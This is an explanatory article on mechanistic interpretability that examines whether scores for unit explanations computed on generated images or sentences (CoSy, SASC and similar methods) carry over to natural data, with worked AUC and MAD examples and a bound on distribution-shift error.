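# Whether explanation scores from synthetic inputs hold for real data

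## Explanations of network units and how they are scored

An artificial neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers stand for. Researchers in the field commonly use a short text, such as "coffee mug" or "text in Arabic script", to explain what a single part of a network responds to. Language models now write millions of these explanations, too many to check by hand, so researchers score them automatically. Many scoring methods use a generative model to produce new images or sentences that match the explanation, then measure whether that part of the network reacts to them. The resulting scores may or may not hold for the photographs and documents that a network processes in ordinary use, which were not generated to match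 an explanation.

### Units and activations

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for any part of a network that outputs a single number, called its activation, for a given input. The simplest unit is a neuron. Some units first produce several numbers. A channel in an image network produces one for each position in the image, and a unit in a language model produces one for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers then combine these into one number, usually by taking the average or the maximum.

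The standard version of ResNet18, a small image classifier, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and its last layer has one neuron per class. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses neuron 504, whose class is "coffee mug", as an illustration. Training raised this neuron's activation on pictures of coffee mugs and lowered it on other pictures, so the right explanation is known in advance.

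Neurons further inside a network come with no such label, and some cannot be described briefly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in an older image network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the small language model they studied, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

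Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better-behaved units. An SAE is a second, auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It approximates the list of activations x in a layer as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction in the space of the layer's activations, and each f(x) is how much of that direction is present for the current token. A penalty during training pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a few directions are active at once. Each direction with its f value is an SAE feature, and since f(x) is a single number, an SAE feature counts as a unit. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons and focused on a set of 4,096 SAE features. One of them responds to text in Arabic script. No single neuron in the layer does this, and the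 neuron whose activations most closely track the feature's responds to a mix of non-English languages.

### What an explanation claims

Explanations mostly come from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual procedure for SAE features, in which researchers give a language model a small sample of documents from across the range of the feature's activations and ask for a description of about 10 to 20 tokens. For image networks, some methods choose explanations from a fixed list of labels, while others write free-form explanations, which are called open-vocabulary.

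An explanation of a unit is a claim about far more inputs than the examples that prompted it. Oikarinen and colleagues treat an explanation as a human-readable approximation of the function from inputs to the unit's activations. A good explanation lets a reader tell which inputs activate the unit.

Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature is active. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where the activation exceeds 5, so Arabic script is almost certainly present when the feature is strongly active. The feature is less reliably active when Arabic script is present. In the random examples that Bricken and colleagues inspected, it was inactive on five occurrences of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different SAE feature was active instead. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic letter in two,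 the feature typically activates only on the second piece. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and an automatic test for Arabic script was 0.74. "Arabic script" is thus a good explanation with known exceptions, which an evaluation would have missed if it had checked only the tokens on which the feature is active. Oikarinen and colleagues call the share of activating inputs that contain the concept recall, and the share of concept inputs that activate the unit precision, though some papers swap the names.

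The discussion so far concerns the network's inputs. A unit also affects the network's output, which is a separate question with its own evidence. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found an SAE feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations are essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. In this case, the feature's effect on the output matches the inputs that activate it.

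An explanation that predicts what activates a unit may not predict the unit's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but whose amplification pushes the model's output towards war. Together, the inputs and the effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Descriptions written from activating inputs were systematically better at predicting what activates a feature, while descriptions written from the words a feature promotes were better at predicting its effect on the output, with gaps that often reached 15 to 30 percent. Recent work such as *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore reports both an input score and an output score. The synthetic-input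 scores discussed here are input scores, so a high one is no evidence that amplifying the unit will steer the model in the direction its explanation suggests.

### Natural and synthetic test inputs

One direction of the claim, that the concept is present when the unit is active, is fairly easy to check on real data. A researcher gathers inputs that activate the unit and looks at them. Templeton and colleagues did this with about 1,000 activations per feature and had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well each text fitted the explanation. The texts that produced strong activations fitted very well.

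Checking the other direction requires inputs that contain the concept and were chosen without looking at the unit, plus a control set to compare them with. Natural inputs, drawn from an existing dataset, are the obvious choice for both, but somebody has to find the ones that contain the concept. If 0.13% of tokens are in Arabic script, a random sample of 10,000 would hold about 13 of them. Bricken and colleagues could search millions of tokens because the Unicode standard defines which characters are Arabic, so a few lines of code can find them. They note that a comparable test for texts about fantasy games would be difficult to write. Human labelling is slow and, for rare concepts, error-prone, since nearly everything the labellers see is irrelevant. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, cost is one of the main reasons why existing studies show human raters only strongly activating inputs,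 which leaves half of the claim untested.

Open-vocabulary explanations are even harder to test on real data, because no dataset has labels for everything a language model might write. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) labels image neurons by starting with the ImageNet class names and letting a language model propose alternatives over several rounds. One neuron was first labelled "pool table" but activated more strongly for "weightlifting". That is not an ImageNet class, so someone would have to collect natural photographs of weightlifting to test the new label on them.

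Tests that use natural text can also be unsound if the way the text is cropped and marked reveals the answer. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a widely used procedure in which a language model reads an explanation and a snippet of real text with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Nearly all the snippets with an active feature had been cropped so that the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked reached an accuracy of 0.979 over 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct where the marks were, and the rule's accuracy is 0.880 under a more cautious reconstruction, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

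Synthetic inputs avoid the search because a generative model can produce as many matching images or sentences as the test needs. The researcher gives the model the explanation as a prompt, which also serves as the label. Zaigrajew and colleagues prompt an image generator for "a realistic photo" of the concept and vary the camera angle and lighting. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a language model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. This works as easily for weightlifting and fantasy games as for coffee mugs, provided the generator can produce the concept. Kopf and colleagues, who built the first general scoring procedure of this kind for image networks, acknowledge that a concept may be missing from the generator's training data and that very abstract concepts may be hard to generate.

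A drawback of synthetic test inputs is that they come from a different source than the inputs the explanation is about. Statisticians call this distribution shift: the mix of cases on which someone measures performance differs from the mix on which the performance matters. For example, twenty faultless driving lessons on dry Sunday mornings are real evidence of how a learner drives in those conditions, but much weaker evidence of how they would drive on a wet Friday at rush hour, even though the driver, the car and the rules of the road are the same. Similarly, when explanations are scored on synthetic inputs, the network and the unit stay the same while the inputs change. A generator asked for a coffee mug may return one large, well-lit mug in the centre of the picture, whereas people's own photographs also contain mugs half hidden behind a laptop.

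Templeton and colleagues did not systematically measure how reliably their features activate on matching text, citing the difficulty of generating text about a concept "in an unbiased fashion". As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language. This check used natural text, but only a handful of sentences about one very famous bridge.

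### The two inferences and what depends on them

Researchers want to conclude from a high synthetic score that natural inputs containing the concept also activate the unit, and that the explanation is therefore credible. They want to treat a low score as showing that the explanation is wrong. Distribution shift can invalidate either inference, in different ways.

Suppose a neuron responds to any shiny object photographed from close by, and its explanation is "coffee mug". Kopf and colleagues' default prompt is for a realistic photo of a *close up* of the concept. The neuron would therefore activate on the synthetic mugs, and the explanation would get a high score on them but a lower one on ordinary photographs of mugs.

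The opposite failure may already have happened. Kopf and colleagues found that MILAN, a method that writes free-form descriptions of image neurons, scored close to random guessing. MILAN tends to produce phrases like "white areas" and "similar patterns", and they acknowledge that the image generator's trouble drawing these probably contributed a good deal to the low scores. They also argue that an explanation should be understandable, which is a fair objection to "similar patterns". But "white areas" could accurately describe what some neuron responds to, and a generator's inability to illustrate it isn't evidence that it is false.

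Both inferences also need a reference distribution, which specifies which natural inputs are meant. Oikarinen and colleagues point to earlier work on the language model BERT, in which neurons seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset but appeared to do something completely different on another. An explanation can hold for one kind of natural text, such as encyclopedia articles, and fail for another, such as novels.

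Much of the practical interest in synthetic scores is in ranking explanation methods. Kopf and colleagues used them to compare three methods across six image networks, and Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same benchmark in 2026 to show that LINE outperforms its rivals. LINE also uses synthetic images to choose its labels, so similar inputs are used both to find the explanation and to grade it. The ranking may depend on which score is used. On two networks trained on photographs of places, LINE has the best synthetic score. On average, an image made for its label activates the neuron more than a control image does in 93% of comparisons on one network and 94% on the other. But when Zaigrajew and colleagues instead correlate each neuron's activations with a separate model's rating of how well each image fits the label, a competing method, Describe-and-Dissect, scores higher than LINE on both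 networks. The gaps between methods are small compared with the variation between neurons, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal.

A shift that raised every method's score by the same amount would not change their ranking, but deciding whether to rely on a particular explanation requires a score whose absolute level is meaningful. Automatic scores are also hardest to replace for this second use, because so many features need explaining. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features, of which some 65% never activated in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving around 12 million to explain. Evaluations at this scale commonly follow the steps that *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) sets out: a language model writes the explanations, an automatic procedure scores them, and the scores for individual features are combined into one figure for the whole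 SAE. Averaging over many features reduces random error, but it does not remove a bias that the synthetic inputs introduce across all features.

Researchers then use the explanations for other purposes. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* cites research in which an SAE feature described as "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted how much attention news items would attract. The prediction requires only the feature's activations, but the finding that surprise attracts readers also depends on the description. If that description fits only sentences that a language model wrote on request, the feature may still predict engagement for some other, unidentified reason.

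## How scores are computed from synthetic inputs

A synthetic score compares a unit's activations on inputs that a generator made to match the explanation with its activations on controls. Scoring methods differ in where the controls come from, how many inputs they use and how they compare the two sets of activations. These choices can change whether an explanation passes, even when the unit's behavior is identical.

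### CoSy

If an explanation method labels a channel in ResNet18 "coffee mug", CoSy, Kopf and colleagues' procedure, inserts that label into its close-up prompt and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to produce 50 pictures. For networks trained on photographs of places, the prompt is just "photo of" followed by the label, because this produced pictures slightly closer to natural photographs of scenes. Generation is slow, taking about 12 minutes on three data-centre graphics cards to produce 50 pictures for each of three explanations.

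The network then processes the synthetic pictures and the controls, which are natural photographs. For a network trained on ImageNet, the controls are ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 photographs per class. CoSy averages the channel's activations over all positions in each picture.

Averaging makes the result depend on how much of the picture the concept fills. Suppose the channel has 49 positions and produces a 5 wherever part of a mug is visible and a 0 everywhere else. A close-up in which the mug covers 40 positions gets an average of 4.1, while a kitchen scene where a mug on a shelf covers two gets 0.2. The channel detects both mugs perfectly, but the close-up's average is twenty times as high. Asking the generator for close-ups therefore tends to raise the score of a correct explanation.

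### AUC and MAD

Kopf and colleagues compare the two lists of activations in two ways. Let b be an activation on one of the m synthetic pictures and a be an activation on one of the n controls.

AUC = (number of pairs in which b > a) / (m × n)

AUC (area under the curve) compares every synthetic picture with every control to estimate the probability that a random synthetic picture activates the unit more than a random control does. A value of 1 means every synthetic picture activates the unit more than every control does, and 0.5 is the value expected by chance.

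MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / s

MAD is the mean activation difference, and s is the sample standard deviation of the control activations, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator.

Suppose the activations are 2, 5, 6 and 7 on four synthetic pictures, and 0, 1, 1, 3 and 5 on five controls. Pairing each synthetic picture with each control gives 4 × 5 = 20 pairs.

| Synthetic activation | Lower controls | Equal controls |
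|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 5 | 0 |

The synthetic picture has the higher value in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUC is 17/20 = 0.85. CoSy's published formula counts the tie between 5 and 5 as 0. The more common convention counts a tie as one half, which makes the AUC 17.5/20 = 0.875.

For the MAD, the synthetic mean is 20/4 = 5 and the control mean is 10/5 = 2. The controls' squared distances from 2 are 4, 1, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 16, so their standard deviation is √(16/4) = 2. The MAD is therefore (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5, so the average synthetic picture activates the unit one and a half standard deviations more than the average control.

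The two measures have different weaknesses. A single unusual image can produce a high MAD. If the strongest synthetic activation were 27 instead of 7, the MAD would rise from 1.5 to 4, while the AUC would stay at 0.85. AUC's weakness is that it cannot exceed 1. Adding 4 to every synthetic activation in the original example brings the AUC to 1 and the MAD to 3.5. Adding another 4 raises the MAD to 5.5 but leaves the AUC at 1.

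Zaigrajew and colleagues report that AUC often reaches this ceiling, and they use the plain mean activation instead to guide LINE's search for labels. In their 2026 comparison of methods, they still report both CoSy measures, on 100 neurons in each network.

AUC and MAD can also rank explanation methods differently. Kopf and colleagues compared INVERT, which picks the label with the highest AUC on labelled photographs, with CLIP-Dissect, which uses a separate image-and-text model to match words to a neuron's activations. On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT scored higher on AUC (0.96 against 0.95) and CLIP-Dissect scored higher on MAD (4.98 against 4.62). They acknowledge that AUC may favour INVERT, since INVERT optimises AUC.

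Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. Kopf and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.93 for INVERT on one layer of ResNet18, while Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.85 on the same layer. On ResNet50, the averages are 0.96 and 0.88, respectively. Each team drew its own sample of neurons, but given the spread between neurons, the gap is several times larger than sampling alone would be expected to produce. Some other detail of the set-up probably differs too, so a score of 0.9 means little without the exact settings.

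CoSy's formulas need care with SAE features, which are exactly zero on most inputs. Suppose a feature is active on half of the inputs that match its explanation and on only 1% of the controls, and always more strongly on the matching inputs. Most people would call this a decent explanation. The AUC is about 0.75 if ties count as half, but the strict formula counts ties between zeros as losses and gives 0.5, the same as chance. MAD has the opposite problem. If the feature is zero on nearly all controls, s is tiny and the MAD can be enormous. If the feature is zero on every control, the MAD is undefined.

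Some researchers count activating pictures instead of averaging activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) reports an "activation rate", the share of generated pictures that strongly activate the neuron. A single outlier has little effect on this rate, but the result depends on the threshold chosen for a strong activation.

### Scores from generated text

For language models, the generator can be another language model. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method of this kind, SASC (Summarize and Score), in *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models*. It works for anything that turns a text into a single number, and they applied it to units of the language model BERT and to statistical models of how small regions of the human brain respond to speech.

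SASC starts from a corpus of natural text. It finds the three-word phrases that activate the unit most, and GPT-3 proposes five explanations of what they have in common. For each explanation, GPT-3 then writes ten phrases that are "similar to the concept" and ten that are "not similar to the concept". The score is

score = (mean activation on related text − mean activation on unrelated text) / σ

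where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's activations on the natural corpus. The formula looks like MAD, but here the controls are synthetic as well. Natural text enters only through σ, which sets the scale: a score of 1 means that related text activates the unit more than unrelated text by one standard deviation of its ordinary variation.

SASC keeps the highest-scoring of the five explanations and reports that same score. Luck in the choice of 20 phrases therefore inflates the reported score somewhat. This selection also complicates a comparison with explanations that people had written for some of the BERT units. SASC's explanations scored 1.6 on average and the human ones 1.0, but only SASC's had been selected for high scores.

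Two explanations with nearly the same meaning can score very differently. For one unit in that comparison, the human explanation, "left. Verb. leaving, exiting", scored 4.44, while SASC's, "leaving or being left", scored 0.90. Perhaps GPT-3 kept using the word "left" when given the human explanation but described departures in other words when given SASC's. If so, the score depends on how the generator interprets an explanation as well as on whether the explanation is true.

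Singh and colleagues also tested SASC on 54 artificial units whose correct explanation they knew. Each unit measured how close a text was in meaning to a phrase such as "sports" or "physics". SASC recovered the right explanation for 88% of them, and explanations with higher scores were more often right. This is good evidence that the score can rank explanations of units that track meaning, but weaker evidence about real units, which may also respond to a text's style or punctuation.

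Gur-Arieh and colleagues use a simpler test that gives a pass or a fail. They prompt the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to write ten sentences. For the five that should activate the feature, they instruct Gemini to use words from the explanation, interpret it literally and not generalise. The other five should be "completely unrelated" to the explanation.

The model under study then processes all ten sentences. Since a feature may respond to a single word, each sentence's activation is the maximum over its tokens. The explanation passes if the mean activation is higher for the five matching sentences than for the five unrelated ones.

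With the maximum, one suitable word is enough to activate the feature. Longer explanations may therefore score higher. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative explanation makes Gemini more likely to include at least one activating token.

### What a pass on ten sentences requires

A small difference in means is enough for an explanation to pass. If the feature's activations are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.3 on the five matching sentences and all zero on the unrelated ones, the means are 0.06 and 0, and the explanation passes. A single extreme value can also reverse the result. If the activations are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0 on the matching sentences and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9 on the unrelated ones, the means are 1.6 and 1.8. The explanation fails, even though the feature was active on four of the five matching sentences and only one of the unrelated ones.

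A short calculation shows how little the test can distinguish. Suppose that a feature never activates on unrelated sentences and activates on a share q of matching ones, independently of each other. The explanation then passes unless all five matching sentences leave the feature at zero:

probability of a pass = 1 − (1 − q)⁵

If the feature responds to only one matching sentence in five (q = 0.2), the explanation passes 67% of the time. At q = 0.5 it passes 97% of the time, and at q = 0.9 almost always. An explanation that holds for half of its sentences therefore passes nearly as often as one that holds for almost all of them.

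A useless explanation's pass rate depends on the type of unit. An ordinary neuron produces a non-zero number for almost every sentence. If the explanation has nothing to do with the neuron, and the two sets of sentences don't differ in any other way that affects it, either set is equally likely to have the higher mean, so the explanation passes half the time. For an SAE feature that activates on 1% of sentences regardless of their topic, the chance that any of the ten sentences activates it is about 10%, and the explanation passes about 5% of the time. A pass rate of 60% would be poor for neurons but far above chance for rare SAE features. This may partly explain why one type of description in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results passed for 71% of the neurons in one model but only 6% of the SAE features in another.

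If a feature is zero on all ten sentences, as can happen with sparse features, both means are zero and the explanation fails, because zero is not greater than zero. The test records the same failure whether the explanation is wrong, the feature hardly ever activates on anything, or the explanation is right but leaves out a detail that Gemini's sentences also lack. For example, a feature for legal citations might activate only after a whole paragraph of legal text.

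More sentences would help. With q = 0.2, a feature would stay at zero on all five matching sentences about a third of the time, but on all 50 only about once in 70,000 tests. A feature that stayed at zero on 50 varied sentences would be fairly strong evidence against its explanation, at least for the kind of text Gemini writes.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold may oversimplify how a feature behaves. They used it to compare methods across thousands of features, where random errors largely average out. The threshold is much less suitable for deciding whether to trust the explanation of a single feature.

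### Agents that design their own test images

The methods above fix the prompts in advance. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system that designs its own experiments. MAIA is a model that handles both images and text, with tools for generating pictures, editing them and finding the natural pictures that activate a unit most. It can use the results of one experiment to plan the next.

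*AnyBottle* (2026) still uses MAIA to label units and prints the agent's instructions. The agent starts with natural pictures that strongly activate the unit. It then writes short programs that generate or edit pictures, preferably with one to three prompts or edits per experiment, and reads the activations. After 25 rounds, it receives a further prompt to conclude. It produces a description and a label, so MAIA mainly finds explanations, which a procedure like CoSy can score afterwards.

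Editing pictures allows a comparison that CoSy doesn't offer. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an agent modelled on MAIA that can, for example, change the colour of a suit in a picture and measure how the network's output changes. If the edit changes nothing else, the original is an almost ideal control for the edited version. After reaching a conclusion, the agent tests it on newly generated pictures and resumes its experiments if the results don't fit. These repeated checks probably catch many mistakes. But the agent has then adjusted its conclusion to fit synthetic pictures, so a good result on more of them is weaker evidence than it would be for an explanation from another source.

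### Natural or generated controls

CoSy compares synthetic images of a concept with natural control images. The synthetic images differ from the controls both in containing the concept and in being generated, so a high score could be due to either difference.

Suppose a unit's mean activation is 5 on generated pictures of mugs, 4 on generated pictures without mugs and 1 on natural photographs without mugs. CoSy compares the 5 with the 1 and finds a difference of 4. Only 1 of those 4 points is due to the mugs, and the other 3 come from something generated pictures share, such as smooth surfaces or a blurred background. The explanation "teapot" or "hammer" could therefore score about as well as "mug" for this unit.

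Scoring deliberately wrong explanations can reveal such a unit. When Kopf and colleagues gave output neurons randomly chosen explanations, the average AUC was close to 0.5, so these neurons did not generally respond more to generated pictures. But training does not tie neurons further inside the network to one class of object, and some of them may well respond to a blurred background.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses generated pictures to test explanations of neurons in the visual system of monkeys. The procedure shifts, rotates and rescales each generated picture, takes the version with the best response, and ranks that response among the neuron's predicted responses to 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Taking the best of several versions raises the response by itself, so random natural photographs go through the same treatment as a control. This is a sensible precaution against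 an effect of the shifting and rescaling. Another aim is to rule out incidental properties of generated pictures, but the control photographs cannot do this because they are not generated.

Natural controls may also contain the concept. This hardly matters for coffee mugs, since only 50 of the 50,000 ImageNet controls belong to that class. When Kopf and colleagues removed the neuron's own class from the controls, the average AUC for ResNet18 stayed at 0.98. It matters more for broad explanations. If 40% of the controls are outdoor scenes, a perfect detector of outdoor scenes ranks the synthetic images above the other 60% but does no better than chance against the 40%, which gives an AUC of 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8.

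Generated controls avoid the main problem. In SASC and in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, the same language model writes both sets of text, so subtracting the means cancels any writing pattern that appears equally in both. In the mug example, generated controls would give the correct difference of 1.

The weakness of generated controls is that the language model is told to avoid the concept, which people rarely set out to do when they write. If the concept is bridges, the model may write that "there was no bridge in sight", which could activate a bridge feature. Or it may write only about a few safe subjects, such as the weather or breakfast. If the feature also responds to breakfast, its correct explanation unfairly loses points.

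Control sentences that are very far from the concept can also make the test too easy. If they were all about breakfast, a feature that responds to any large structure would pass as a "bridge" feature, because none of them would mention a tower or a dam. A large natural corpus mentions towers and dams at their usual frequency, so some of its sentences would activate the feature and lower the score.

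Singh and colleagues note that a language model that writes the unrelated text badly may bias the score, and they suggest using samples from a generic corpus instead. Their artificial units give a little evidence on what the generated controls add. These units responded most to text written for their own explanation, and subtracting the response to the unrelated text made this pattern slightly less clear. The controls thus added some noise and no visible benefit. However, generated controls are meant to remove the bias from units that respond to generated text as such, and these units had little reason to do so. *FADE* (2025), a later scoring method for text, uses a whole natural dataset as controls for its synthetic sentences, so it has the same problem as CoSy.

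A generator can also produce controls without being told to avoid anything. To score 50 neurons, CoSy already generates pictures for 50 explanations. The pictures for "hammer" and "submarine" could serve as controls for "coffee mug", since they come from the same generator and the same prompt. A unit's preference for generated close-ups would then raise its activations on the mug pictures and the controls equally. The score would still describe only how the unit responds to generated pictures, since none of these comparisons includes a natural photograph of a mug.

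## What a synthetic score estimates and how distribution shift changes it

"Coffee mug" is a claim about natural photographs of mugs, but CoSy scores it by comparing generated mugs with control photographs. Three groups of inputs therefore matter:

- N: natural inputs that contain the concept, such as people's own photographs of mugs
- S: synthetic inputs that a generator produces for the concept
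- C: the controls

Each group is a distribution, a source of examples with its own mix of cases. Let AUC(S) be the AUC of inputs from S against controls from C, with ties counted as half, and let AUC(N) be the same for inputs from N.

An evaluation that draws its inputs from S and C estimates AUC(S), but researchers want to know AUC(N). The error due to distribution shift is AUC(S) − AUC(N). For MAD, it is the difference between the mean activations on S and N, divided by the controls' standard deviation. Researchers can infer almost nothing about the size of this error from the score, because the calculation uses no inputs from N except any among the controls.

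The error has no definite size until someone decides what N contains. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) separate choosing a comparison distribution from approximating an agreed one. They study explanations of single predictions, such as a bank's reasons for refusing a loan, rather than explanations of units. Researchers at a US bank proposed finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant, and illustrated the procedure with a reference at a favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference applicant who only just qualifies, because a refusal should tell people where they fell short. More data cannot settle which reference to use, because the two comparisons address different questions.

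Whether the explanation "coffee mug" should hold for ImageNet photographs or for video from a kitchen robot depends on what the explanation is for. Once someone has chosen the data, generated pictures are one way to approximate it, and it makes sense to ask how good the approximation is.

### Four sources of error

A synthetic score can mislead when the generator depicts the wrong concept or only typical cases of the right one, when its images differ in style from natural ones, or when the controls already contain the concept.

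Generators often depict the wrong concept when a word has several meanings. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022) reports that the image generator DALL-E 2 drew "fan" as a cooling device by default. Given "a fan at a hot sports event", it drew both a cooling device and a sports fan. *Follow the Flow* (2025) describes the same tendency to draw a word's most common meaning in more recent generators, with "bat", "bow" and "crane" as examples.

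Suppose a unit responds to cranes (the birds) and its explanation is "crane". If 80% of the generated pictures show construction machinery, which activates the unit no more than the controls do (an AUC of 0.5), and the other 20% have an AUC of 0.99, the overall AUC is 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. The explanation is correct but scores only slightly above chance. One remedy is to write "crane (bird)". *Follow the Flow* instead replaces the generator's internal representation of the ambiguous word with that of the intended meaning, and 95% of the resulting pictures matched that meaning. Both remedies require someone to know which meaning is intended.

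Even when a generator produces pictures of the right concept, it may produce only typical examples. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) compared generated and real pictures of 41 concepts. The researchers took two separate sets of pictures of the same concept and computed for each the direction in a network's activations that distinguishes that set from other pictures. At every set size, the two directions were more alike for generated pictures than for real ones, which suggests that the generated pictures varied less.

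Suppose 60% of natural mug photographs show a whole mug from the side, and the rest show mugs from above or half hidden. If a unit always ranks the side views above the controls but does no better than chance on the rest, AUC(N) is 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8. If a generator produces only side views, the AUC on its images is 1.

Choosing the prompt whose pictures most resemble natural ones doesn't necessarily help. Kopf and colleagues chose their close-up prompt for ImageNet this way, but of the five prompts they tried with Stable Diffusion XL, it also produced the pictures most similar to one another. This can happen because pictures near the middle of a varied collection can have a high average similarity to the collection without covering its range. For photographs of places, however, the best prompt by this measure did not produce the most uniform pictures.

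A difference in style can affect the score even if the generator covers every kind of mug. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* tested this with a network trained on aerial images. A generator asked for a highway will probably draw it as seen from the road, not from the air. The paper counts a generated picture as activating a neuron if it produces a higher activation than 99% of natural pictures do. For explanations from CLIP-Dissect, an average of 43% of generated pictures activated the neuron in the aerial network, compared with 57% in a network trained on ordinary photographs of places.

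The generated pictures may account for only part of this drop. CLIP-Dissect's explanations of output neurons were also less similar to the correct class names on the aerial network (0.72 compared with 0.79), so the explanations were probably worse. The two networks also learned different tasks. The comparison is consistent with an effect of style and viewpoint but does not isolate it.

Style can also raise a score, and in the extreme case an image can score highly without recognisable content. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) notes that an image adjusted freely to maximise a neuron's activation can activate it strongly without resembling any natural image that the neuron detects. CoSy's generator receives only a text prompt, so this is unlikely to happen to the same degree. This is a greater concern for methods that use a unit's activations to decide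 what to generate next.

### Controls that contain the concept

The fourth source of error would remain even if the generated pictures were perfect. Suppose a share p of the controls contains the concept, and every input with the concept activates the unit more than every input without it. Suppose also that S and N produce the same distribution of activations, so there is no shift.

With probability 1 − p, a random control lacks the concept, and the synthetic input always has the higher activation. With probability p, the control contains the concept. Both activations then come from the same distribution, so either is equally likely to be higher, and the comparison contributes one half on average. Therefore

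AUC = (1 − p) × 1 + p × ½ = 1 − p/2

Without shift, no explanation can score higher than this, because a less accurate one would also lose some comparisons with the controls that lack the concept. The limit is 0.9995 for coffee mugs, but only 0.8 for the earlier example of outdoor scenes, which made up 40% of the controls. A researcher who knows p can correct the AUC by subtracting p/2 and dividing the result by 1 − p.

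The limit no longer holds if synthetic inputs activate the unit more than natural ones do. Kopf and colleagues found that, for output neurons of four networks, the median activation was slightly higher on synthetic pictures than on natural pictures of the same class.

A score above the limit can therefore reveal shift. Suppose the explanation "outdoor scene" gets an AUC of 0.95 although its limit is 0.8. The 60% of controls that are not outdoor scenes can contribute at most 0.6, so at least 0.35 must come from the 40% that are. Synthetic outdoor scenes must activate the unit more than natural ones in at least 0.35/0.4 = 87.5% of comparisons. Random error aside, the synthetic scenes cannot be equivalent to natural ones for this unit.

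MAD is more sensitive than AUC to a few controls that contain the concept, because they increase the standard deviation by which MAD divides. When Kopf and colleagues removed each neuron's own class from the controls for the image network ViT-B/16, the average AUC stayed at 0.99 but the average MAD rose from 13.1 to 14.7. A rough calculation accounts for most of this difference. If the other controls have a standard deviation of 1, and the 0.1% of controls in the neuron's class have a mean activation 14.7 higher, including that 0.1% adds about 0.001 × 14.7² = 0.22 to the variance. The standard deviation then rises to 1.10, and the MAD falls to about 13.3.

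### How large the error can be

The AUC error cannot exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of the unit's activations on S and N. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. If 70% of synthetic inputs and 50% of natural ones produce an activation above 3, and no other event differs more in probability, the distance is 0.2. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

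Call the distance between the two distributions of activations d. The proof takes three steps:

1. Pick a single control with activation a. Synthetic inputs have some probability of an activation above a, and some probability of an activation of at least a. The average of these two probabilities is the AUC against this one control, because it counts ties as half.
2. "Above a" and "at least a" are both events, so the probability of each differs by at most d between synthetic and natural inputs. The average of the two probabilities therefore also differs by at most d.
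3. The full AUC is the average of these single-control AUCs over all controls. Since the difference is at most d for every control, it is at most d on average.

A further step connects the activations to the inputs themselves. Let D be the total variation distance between S and N. Every event about activations is also an event about inputs, since "the activation is above 3" picks out a particular set of pictures. D is the largest difference over all sets of pictures, which include these, so d cannot be larger than D. Together,

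|AUC(S) − AUC(N)| ≤ d ≤ D

Synthetic inputs can therefore differ greatly from natural ones and still give a valid score. If every generated picture had a faint pixel pattern that no photograph has, a program could tell the two apart perfectly and D would be 1. But if the unit ignored the pattern and the pictures were otherwise equivalent, d would be 0 and the AUC would be exactly right. Low similarity between the pictures is a reason to check the activations, but does not by itself show that the score is wrong.

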